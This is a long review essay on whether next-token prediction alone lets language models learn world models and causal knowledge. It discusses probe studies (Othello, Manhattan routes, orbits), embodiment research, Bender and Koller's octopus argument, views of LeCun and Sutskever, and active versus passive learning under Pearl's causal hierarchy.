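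Balcells and colleagues then altered the activations for the last ten letters to match a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use the information, though the alteration may have worked only through the part of the belief that determines the next letter. The researchers also chose sources the models could predict well. Even so, the main model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Its activations contained more information about the source than its predictions showed.

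Testing for belief states is harder in ordinary English because nobody knows all the hidden states behind it. Jerpelea (2026) addressed this in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by adding a hidden state himself. While a small Google model wrote ordinary prose, he nudged its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. From one token to the next, the active direction usually stayed the same, and otherwise it moved to a neighbouring position on the ring. He then trained a new model on about 100 million tokens of the resulting text.

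A probe of this model recovered the beliefs of an ideal observer, who knew exactly how the text was made, with an R² of only 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the observer. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, had an R² of 0.41. Most of the result therefore came from recognising the traces of each direction, and only a little from predicting which direction was likely to follow. The model's average activations for the eight directions were better evidence that it had learned the ring. They fitted a ring in the true order better than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while the control model's did not. The study is a single-author preprint, but it suggests that a transformer can find a fairly faint hidden cause in realistic text.

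### Boards and maps

The best-known evidence for world models in text-trained systems comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. They found a representation of the board inside the model and showed that this representation affected the model's predictions.

The model was given neither the board nor the rules. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that its training also gave it no incentive to win, because the moves in its data were random legal ones and its only task was to predict legal moves. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, by contrast, learn which moves help them win.

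Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on a shared representation of the reality behind the data. The Othello result fits this proposal but supports it only weakly, because all seven models learned from the same game.

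Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the approximate locations of places, and the dates of historical figures and events, from the activations of Llama-2 models. The models had learned about places by predicting text, without being taught to map them. People write a great deal about where places are, so the result shows that a model can organise scattered facts in a useful way, but not that it has found something its sources left out.

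### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

A list of Othello moves determines the position on the board, so a sufficiently powerful program could reconstruct the board from the list, even though the list doesn't understand Othello. Similarly, a probe's success may show only that the board can be worked out from a model's internal state, not that the model has worked it out. To reduce the risk of misreading a result, researchers use simple probes and check that the probes fail on shuffled data.

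Even a simple probe can mislead. Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and that a probe cannot show which one the model relies on. Changing the activations, as Li and Balcells did, gives better evidence. Another method is to ignore the activations and test whether the model behaves as if it had a coherent picture of the world.

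Checking whether a model's next step is legal is not enough to show that it has learned a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four where each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full.

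They also prove that a model has recovered the rules of such a world if it is exactly right about which tokens can come next after every possible history. The Connect Four program shows that a model can be very nearly right about these tokens without coming close to recovering the rules. This is a serious gap in the argument from prediction, which is about perfect predictors, because real models are imperfect.

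### Street maps that do not fit together

To see how much the gap matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for journeys in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as north or east. Each model learned from one kind of route: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, or random walks. For each kind, they trained models with 89 million and 1.5 billion weights and kept the better one.

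The models seemed excellent at first. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a model gave consistent answers about the same place. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the traveller has the same destination, the same moves should be possible from there. If the intersection or destination differs, some series of moves should be possible in one case but not the other. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen move with a random legal one.

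| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Recognises two histories as the same situation | Finds moves that separate two situations | Routes still valid with a 10% chance of a detour at each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, distances altered | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A probe could usually identify the traveller's location, but the models trained on shortest routes rarely treated two ways of reaching the same place as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They got a much better map from correct directions with errors added at the model's error rate, so occasional errors alone don't explain the problem.

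The random-walk model still found valid routes 97% of the time when half of its moves were replaced at random. So an incoherent map can be good enough for a difficult task, at least if the model was trained on many unusual journeys.

Purposeful journeys along the shortest routes made worse training data than random walks. Efficient journeys contain few wrong turns, and so few examples of recovering from them, while random walks cover much more of the map. The amount of data also differed, which weakens the comparison: there were 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes. But Othello showed the same pattern. A model trained on randomly generated games recognised equivalent positions and handled forced moves well, whereas one trained on championship games did badly at both. The models' failures therefore do not seem to come from a lack of examples of goal-directed behaviour.

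Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 treated the sets as equivalent only 21% of the time. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5, did so 53% of the time. All of these models are now old, so the result is better evidence that a model can answer well and still be inconsistent than it is of how current systems behave.

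### Orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of distance. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million weights, which predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

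They then trained it further on a few examples of the force acting on each planet. If the model had already been using something like Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly, but its predictions were poor. A separate program then searched for a formula that fitted those predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the correct law when they applied it to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

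A small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also went badly. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The instructions called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force. Any of these models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they presumably failed to recognise that it applied. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

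*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit model's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The model therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together in space, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues instead gave their model ordinary numerical coordinates, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

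The model then learned different things depending on how many positions it received as input. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two positions, they recovered the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues compare the first model to Kepler and the second to Newton. However, their evidence comes only from probes. In their simulations the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input, so finding the force in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it to predict.

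The Kepler-like model also made better long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. This counts against the idea that good prediction must lead to the deepest explanation. With only one kind of data, a model learns whatever works best for the task, which may be a curve rather than the law behind it. Text about physics describes falling apples, tides and spacecraft as well as planets, so learning one law may save much more effort there. The orbit experiments do not test this.

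The results don't do much to support the claim that AI systems need goals and self-organisation to acquire knowledge, either. Liu and colleagues changed the data format, the noise and how much of the past the model could see, but they did not give it a goal. Kepler's laws are also knowledge. An astronomer who knew only those laws would know a lot about how the planets move, though not why.

Vafa and colleagues found that learning to predict helped models with new tasks. They taught Othello models to judge which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without this pretraining. When reconstructing the board, the pretrained models often got it wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to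 predict legal moves.

### What text leaves out of human concepts

A model that can predict sentences about roses may still lack much of what people know about them. Qihui Xu and colleagues investigated which parts of human concepts a model can learn from language, first in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) and then in a revised version published in 2025. They compared how language models and people rate words, for example on how emotionally arousing a word is or how strongly people experience the thing it names by touch.

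The models came close to people on features such as emotion, salience and how easily one can picture something. They did considerably worse on sensory features and those related to moving the body. Xu and colleagues conclude that learning from language alone gives poor knowledge of these features. Models that also learned from images did better, and the researchers suggest that partial sensory input might be enough to produce human-like concepts.

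*The Grounding Gap* (2026) extends the comparison to abstract concepts. It takes two experiments in which people listed the properties of a concept, repeats them with 21 language models, and finds a large and consistent difference between people and models. It also finds features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, so the models may have information that they don't produce when they list properties.

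These studies are strong evidence that text-trained models do not have the same concepts as people. They are weaker evidence about what the models know, because the models are scored on how well they agree with people, and people rate "rose" partly by remembering the smell. Where the models do lack information, the obvious remedy is more kinds of data. Learning from photographs is as passive as learning from text, so the improvement from images suggests that the problem was at least partly a lack of sensory data, and doesn't show that the models needed goals.

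### Learning about colour without seeing it

Researchers can test how much a person can learn about something from language by studying what people blind from birth know about colour. These people cannot see, touch or smell colour, so almost everything they know about it comes from what others say.

Blind people know quite a lot about colour. The 2023 *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree most about natural things, such as bananas, and about objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs.

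Some associations that seem to come from vision do not depend entirely on it. Most sighted people think red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age think so too, though less strongly.

There are also gaps in what people learn from language. In a study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but a few could not, and none used colour to sort the items. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. Language evidently conveys striking or useful facts better than those people seldom mention.

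*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* contrasts this evidence with Aristotle's view that thinking is impossible without mental images. Blind people's knowledge of colour counts against the claim that every concept needs its own sensory experience, but it does not show that language would be enough for someone with no senses at all. A blind child can feel the banana, ask what "yellow" means and notice when an answer makes no sense. She also has a body, a human brain and goals, and she learns from far less language than a model does. A language model has to learn about everything the way she learns about colour, with no experience of things like hot soup or heavy boxes to build on.

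Still, a blind expert on colour may know more about wavelengths, pigments and the eye than nearly any sighted person, without ever having seen colour. If a language model lacks only that kind of experience, the limit is real, but the model could still learn most of science and history.

### Prediction as intelligence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, chief technology officer for technology and society at Google, takes the success of language models as evidence about what intelligence is. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he writes that nobody expected a very good next-word predictor to become "a real AI", but that this seems to have happened in 2021 with LaMDA, a large language model from Google. He told an interviewer from the Poggio Lab at MIT that he had not expected it either. He finds it confusing that many researchers still deny that such models have general intelligence. He says the models'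 abilities are uneven, but that they are better than most people at many things.

He explains this by saying that brains do something similar. Penguin Random House's summary of his book *What Is Intelligence?* links his view to the hypothesis that brains evolved to predict the future, and says he considers prediction fundamental to life itself. In a talk at Harvard, described in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he compared the growth of computing power in AI with its growth in brains during evolution.

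Supporters of active inference could accept much of this. They too think that organisms predict, but in order to stay alive. Agüera y Arcas also needs to show that prediction can produce knowledge without that purpose. The link between prediction and life does not establish this, because if every known predictor before 2021 was alive, one could just as well conclude that prediction depends on life.

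His better evidence is therefore what the models can do, which counts heavily against the claim that a system trained this way could never hold a conversation, answer a new question or explain a joke. But the systems that people now compare with experts have had reward training as well as pretraining, and many can use tools and check their own work, so we cannot tell from their abilities how far prediction alone would have taken them. To find out, researchers have to test models on the same tasks before and after the later training.

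## What each side predicts, and how earlier predictions turned out

Some versions of the necessity and sufficiency claims imply that a model will pass or fail certain tests, while others fit any result. The table shows what the testable versions imply about a purely pretrained model. The second column covers the claim that goals are causally necessary, and the third covers the claim that they are necessary in practice. The last row gives a version of each claim that no observation could count against.

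| Test | A learner cannot acquire knowledge without goals | Goals make learning much cheaper | Prediction is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal questions that no text answers directly | The model does no better than guessing, whatever its size | It succeeds, but only with far more data than a learner that can experiment | It works out answers from what texts say about related cases |
| Unfamiliar environments | It fails, and more varied data does not help | It adapts slowly | Its results improve as its training data become more varied |
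| New results | It finds nothing its sources had not found | It finds some, at much greater cost | It finds true results that are absent from its data |
| Data efficiency | No prediction | A learner with a reward or control over its data needs much less of it | No prediction |
| Self-knowledge | It cannot learn what it can and cannot do | It learns this slowly | It learns this from records of its own behaviour |
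| Removing rewards or control over data | The knowledge never appears | The knowledge takes longer to appear | Nothing changes if the data stay the same |
| Form that predicts nothing observable | "Knowledge" means information gained in pursuit of one's own goals | Goals help by some unstated amount | Enough data would do it, with no limit on "enough" |

If the goals must be intrinsic, the second column also applies to reward-trained models, because engineers choose their rewards. A reward-trained model that succeeded would refute this version of the claim, but not a version that accepts assigned goals. The version that requires self-production predicts that every current AI system will fail, while one that requires only self-organisation may predict no failures.

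The sufficiency claim can be true even if a model can't answer every question. If the available records fit two causal explanations equally well, as with the barometer and the storm, no person or model could use those records to choose between them. The claim requires only that such questions become rare when the data are varied enough.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

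The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and cannot help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to achieve:

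$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. The octopus has seen only expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that nothing in its data shows how to pair them with intents.

Some researchers conclude that learning meaning from text alone is impossible in principle. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that this follows easily from some definitions of meaning, and that later papers wrongly cited it as showing a specific fault in current models. When the conclusion follows from a definition in this way, it predicts nothing observable.

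Bender and Koller also say that a text-trained system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". This prediction is hard to refute, because if a model passes a test, a critic can always say the test wasn't sensitive enough. They come close to doing this themselves when they discuss translation. They concede that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if models trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as models trained on translated pairs, but then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding.

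*To Dissect an Octopus* describes the scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that the octopus test has the same severe drawbacks as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

An appendix to the octopus paper contains a clear prediction. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights, to continue the words "Three plus five equals". Its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. The prediction was already false when the paper appeared in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text that could add two-digit numbers almost without error after a few worked examples.

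They also asked GPT-2 about the bear. Its first reply was "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the prompt so that a survival expert was about to answer, one continuation recommended strapping the sticks to one's chest and running away. Chatbots now give sensible advice that varies with the species of bear. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because the web has a lot of advice about bears and a model may have memorised it.

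The comparison with the octopus is misleading because the octopus and a language model learn from different kinds of text. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference, since the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. But it hears only two people, who mostly exchange trivial news. A language model's training texts include textbooks, repair manuals and arguments between strangers, which explain much that those two people would take for granted.

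Bender and Koller also argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus can learn only by memorising. Someone who memorised the sum of every pair of three-digit numbers would need 810,000 answers, but the method taught in schools requires only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from a large collection of English text and a collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They say the model could not answer questions about a photograph. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that patterns in text alone can encode grounding implicitly, and extends the argument to images, sounds and neural signals. If text and photographs have similar enough structure, a system might match them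 without captions, much as a person can match an unlabelled street map to an aerial photograph by the shape of the streets.

Bender and Koller's evidence about children is also less relevant than it seems. In one experiment they cite, English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. But speech sounds are part of the form of language, and Bender and Koller accept that machines learn much of that form from passive data. The infants' failure to learn from television or radio therefore can't be generalised to all passive learners.

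Bender and Koller, whose octopus thought experiment is often cited against language models, allow that a model could learn meaning if developers added photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, to its training text. Photographs would not give the model goals, so Bender and Koller do not hold that AI systems need goals and self-organisation to acquire knowledge.

### The object on the table

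Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more specific example on a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed no text in the world explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even if it were "GPT 5000".

Chatbots now answer such questions routinely. If LeCun meant that no system built mainly on text would ever do so, he was wrong. But many of these systems have also been trained on images and with rewards, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test of his example on a model trained only on text. A model could also have learned the answer from transcripts of the podcast. It would be better to test models by asking about an arrangement that nobody is likely to have described, such as what happens to a marble in a bowl on a tray on a trolley when the trolley stops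 suddenly.

LeCun's mistake was probably to assume that a model can learn only the facts that texts state. Few people write that an object on a table moves when the table does, but many describe waiters carrying trays, and drinks that spill when someone bumps into a table. A general rule about what happens to objects when their support moves would help a model predict all of these passages.

LeCun criticises learning from text alone, but his view also differs from the necessity claim because he thinks passive learning can achieve a great deal. He told Fridman that babies learn how the world works mostly by observation, because they can hardly act, and that nothing rewards them for it. He thought a system could learn about causes by watching other agents act, and that filling in missing parts of text and video was the best available route to intelligence. He thinks drives such as hunger direct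 an animal's behaviour, but that a cat learns almost everything by prediction and only "a tiny sliver" from reward.

In later interviews, LeCun has based his argument on quantities of data. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second. He rounds the total, roughly 6 × 10¹³ bytes, up to 10¹⁴ and compares it with a body of text that would take a person 400,000 years to read. But a blind child receives none of this visual data and still learns a great deal about the world, so the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much a child learns.

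LeCun's examples have also moved towards physical skills. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reports him asking in 2024 why AI systems cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or to clear a dinner table in one go, as a ten-year-old can. These examples illustrate a difference in data efficiency, but a 17-year-old starts driving lessons with years of background knowledge, most of which LeCun attributes to observation.

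### Sutskever on prediction and on data

When Sutskever defended next-token prediction in 2023, Patel suggested that a system that imitates people could match them but not surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. He said that a good enough model, if asked what a person of far greater insight and ability would do, could probably extrapolate from the data of ordinary people. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

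A system that learns to imitate what people write can be right more often than the average writer. Suppose 70% of the people who write about a certain kind of question get the answer right, while the others make various mistakes. A good predictor gives the right answer a probability of about 0.7. If it always chooses the most probable answer, it will be right every time. This method fails when most people make the same mistake, and it doesn't help with questions that nobody has thought about.

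Sutskever also said, in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview with the head of Nvidia, that text is "a projection of the world". Bender and Koller had earlier called the octopus's data a projection of the speakers' intents, and they thought it hopeless to recover the intents from it. The disagreement is partly about whether a learner can reverse a projection. Many shadows of an object can together determine its shape, even when no single shadow does. Microscopists reconstruct molecules from thousands of flat images taken at unknown angles, although the images alone cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. Varied text may likewise determine most of the world's structure but leave some facts undetermined.

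AI systems now outperform most people at many tasks, as Sutskever expected, although this may be partly due to reward training. He told Patel in the 2023 interview that artificial general intelligence would quite likely take a somewhat different form from next-token prediction, and that training data would run out one day.

Sutskever returned to the shortage of data in December 2024, when he told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). He said computing power was growing but there was only one internet. He suggested that AI could generate new data, or compare several answers before choosing one. According to an account of the talk reposted by Low (2024), he also compared data to fossil fuel and thought the existing supply could still take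 AI further.

This prediction has turned out partly right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from later training and extra computation. However, developers still begin with pretraining, and the later stages depend on it.

Sutskever's statement does not contradict his earlier defence of prediction, because a shortage of text would not show that models cannot learn from it. But it does make the sufficiency claim less useful in practice, since text could run out before a model has learned some subject, even if more text would have been enough.

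### Whether text borrows its writers' agency

The people who wrote a model's training texts had already explored the world, run experiments and decided what was worth recording. The model benefits from this work, so its success does not show that knowledge can arise without anyone having goals. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend this point to argue that large models are not intelligent agents.

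Farrell and colleagues begin with what people and other animals do. An animal perceives a changing world, acts on it, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in and sets itself new goals. Humans can also pass on what they find, and writing, print and internet search spread it further. Markets and bureaucracies combine what many people know. A price, for example, summarises many facts about production that no buyer needs to understand. But they say that such technologies would be useless if individuals did not find things out, because without innovation "there would be no point to imitation".

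They place large models among these technologies. A model compresses a vast body of human writing, losing some detail, and lets people search, combine and rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants. People also rate outputs during reward training and write the prompts that get useful answers from the models. On this account, the relatively simple algorithms are not the main reason for the models' success.

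Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, calls language models a new form of information retrieval rather than minds. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell repeat that it is a category error to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. If models kept their accuracy in situations unlike anything in their data, the comparison with a library or a price would be much less convincing.

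But people also learn most of what they know from others. We say a student knows that the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away even if she only read it and depends on astronomers who measured the distance. Farrell and colleagues themselves stress that humans have always depended on culture, and Shalizi observes that culture always passes from mind to mind through some external form, such as speech or diagrams. If the student can gain knowledge from such records, the fact that a model learns from them too doesn't show that it has none.

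Farrell and colleagues could answer that the student can question what she reads, ask for evidence and perhaps measure something herself. They say that large models hallucinate because they have no conception of truth and falsity. This difference is substantial, but it concerns what a learner can do with a record, which researchers can test directly. For example, a model might detect that two sources disagree and identify the more reliable one without having made the original observations.

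The argument is much stronger when applied to a whole society. If everyone only read and nobody investigated, people would stop discovering things. But a person or system can collect new information without pursuing a goal related to it. The Othello and Manhattan models learned more from random moves than from purposeful ones, although people had designed the game and the streets. Farrell and colleagues also accept that large models might find patterns that no individual could see, and that an artificial system could in principle find things out for itself.

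### Reward training and leaked test questions

Comparing a chatbot with the same model before reward training helps to show what each stage of training contributed, but the earlier model's failures are hard to interpret. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but follow the question with more questions, as many texts do. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt reduces this problem.

A new model trained only to predict text may still learn habits that reward training gave to earlier models, because the web now contains a great deal of text written by chatbots. Researchers can avoid this by using only text from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but they then have less data.

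Reward training can also make test scores misleading. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that developers may inadvertently base training tasks on the tests they want their models to pass. Such tasks can prepare a model for a test even if it has never seen the questions. He suggested that this kind of training, together with the models' poor generalisation, could explain why they do better on tests than in real use.

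Sometimes a model has already seen the test questions in its training data. Developers collect text from the web, where people post tests and discuss the answers, so a model can score well by recalling a solution. Bender and Koller's bear example is now famous, so it may be in that text too. Changing the names and numbers in a question helps, but a model may still recognise the method. Questions written after developers finished collecting the training data are safer, provided the answers don't appear in older texts. Leaked questions make the claim that learning patterns from data is enough look stronger than it should, but they can also make reward training look better if the rewarded model has practised on similar material.

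### What a fair test would hold fixed

Researchers could test what control over data contributes by giving two identical learners the same amount of computing power. One would choose what to observe, and the other would receive a recording of the same observations in the same order. If both then did equally well on new questions, control would have been useful only because it produced good data. If the second learner instead received a random sample of observations, researchers could not separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of having better data.

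Rewards raise a similar problem, because a rewarded model produces new material and learns from it. Researchers could compare it with an identical model that never receives a reward and only learns to predict the first model's successful outputs. Farrell and colleagues could object that the second model relies on the first one's efforts. But the claim is that a learner needs goals of its own, so equal success by the second model would be evidence against that claim. If the second model learned less, researchers would also have to check whether the first had gained an advantage by learning from its failures, which the second never saw.

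Both sides would also have to agree on the questions beforehand. Some should have answers that follow from the data but aren't stated in it. A separate test should check whether the data contains enough information to answer these questions, because without that test, a failure might only mean that no learner could have succeeded.

The need for intrinsic goals would be much harder to test. The nearest equivalent might be to compare two simulated creatures with the same experiences and rewards, one of which would cease to exist if its rewards ran out. If both learned the same things, the danger would have made no difference to what they learned. Jaeger would probably object that a simulated creature is never really in danger, but then no experiment on software could test his version of the claim.

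## Whether a learner must choose its own data

Animals usually have both goals and control over what they observe, but researchers can separate the two by giving two learners the same goal and the same observations and letting only one choose what to observe. The expected result depends on how much less data a learner needs when it can choose, and on whether some questions cannot be answered without choosing.

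### What choosing saves

Suppose a line from 0 to 1 has a hidden threshold. Points to its left are labelled "no" and those to its right are labelled "yes". Two learners know this and want to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

The passive learner receives random points with their labels. It can conclude only that the threshold lies in the gap between the rightmost "no" and the leftmost "yes". The active learner asks for the label at 0.5, then at the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on, so each answer halves the gap. After n labels, the gap has a width of

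$$\text{about }\frac{2}{n}\text{ on average (passive)},\qquad \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}\text{ (active)}$$

With 1,000 random points, the gap around the threshold averages about 0.002, and a guess in the middle of it is usually wrong by less than 0.001. The active learner narrows the gap to 1/512, also about 0.002, with nine questions, and to less than 0.001 with a tenth. To locate the threshold a thousand times more precisely, the passive learner needs about a million points, while the active learner needs ten more questions.

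The passive learner learns nothing from most of its data. After 1,000 points, the next one falls inside the gap only about once in 500 times. The rest of the time, the learner can already predict the label, so the expected information gain from the next point is close to zero. Each of the active learner's questions has two equally likely answers, so it provides a full bit.

How much a learner gains by choosing its own data depends on what there is to learn. Halving the gap works only because the learner already knows there is a single threshold. If someone has set 1,000 switches on or off at random, a learner has to check every one, and choosing the order makes no difference.

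Choosing therefore makes it much easier to collect data about some things, which supports the claim that somebody needs to choose in practice, though not necessarily the learner. A reader could learn as much from a list of the ten questions and answers as the person who asked them did, just as someone could learn from the note which box holds the food.

### When more observations do not help

With more data, the passive learner would eventually find the threshold, but it can't answer some questions about causes however long it watches. Suppose two lights, X and Y, are each on half the time and are in the same state 90% of the time. X might control Y through an unreliable connection, Y might control X, or a hidden switch might control both.

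| | X controls Y | Y controls X | A hidden switch controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lights match when nobody interferes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Y is on after someone switches X on | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| X is on after someone switches Y on | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. P(Y=1 | X=1) is the probability that Y is on when X is observed to be on, and it is 0.9 in all three cases. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is the probability that Y is on when someone has switched X on, and it is 0.9 only if X controls Y.

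A billion observations would not favour any of the three explanations, because all three give every observation the same probability. A few experiments would. Suppose someone switches X on ten times and Y comes on in nine of them. The evidence then favours "X controls Y" over "Y controls X" by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9^{9}\times0.1}{0.5^{10}}\approx40$$

As with the barometer, a reader can do the same calculation if the report says that the experimenter switched the light on. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues make this point about language models in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). Experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper, and the same is true of the experiments, repairs and debugging sessions that people describe on the internet.

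A report of experiments can be informative even if it does not say which observations came from interventions. Suppose the experimenter sets X by tossing a coin on half of all occasions but does not record which. If X controls Y, the lights still match 90% of the time. If Y controls X, they match on only 70% of occasions, because on half of them the coin sets X regardless of Y. A reader who also has records from before the experiments began could notice the drop. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Faria and colleagues in which a neural network inferred causal relations from data that contained unmarked interventions.

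### What the causal hierarchy theorem says about passive learners

Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels. The lowest concerns association, or what one can infer about Y from seeing X. The next concerns intervention, or what will happen to Y if someone changes X. The highest concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he gives the example of predicting what will happen if a shop doubles a price. He says one cannot do this from sales data alone, because customers will behave differently when they see the new price.

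The answers to questions at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that observation is the case of an experiment in which nobody changes anything. But for almost all causal models, data from a lower level do not settle the questions at the levels above. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises this result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022. The two lights are a small example of it.

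*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a description of fixed length can be enough to answer every observational question, however many variables there are, but answering every question about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables. Doubling the variables therefore roughly quadruples the information an observer lacks, and even infinite observational data would not supply it. The paper infers that, at least in the worst case, training a model to predict observations need not make it competent at questions about interventions.

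Observation sometimes reveals causes. A car's battery charge and fuel level are unrelated to each other, but both are related to whether the car starts. If starting caused both, they would be related to each other too, so one can reject that explanation without experimenting on the car, unless two influences happen to cancel out exactly. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that an extra source of randomness may also reveal the direction of causation, for example if one event always follows another but a third occurs only some of the time.

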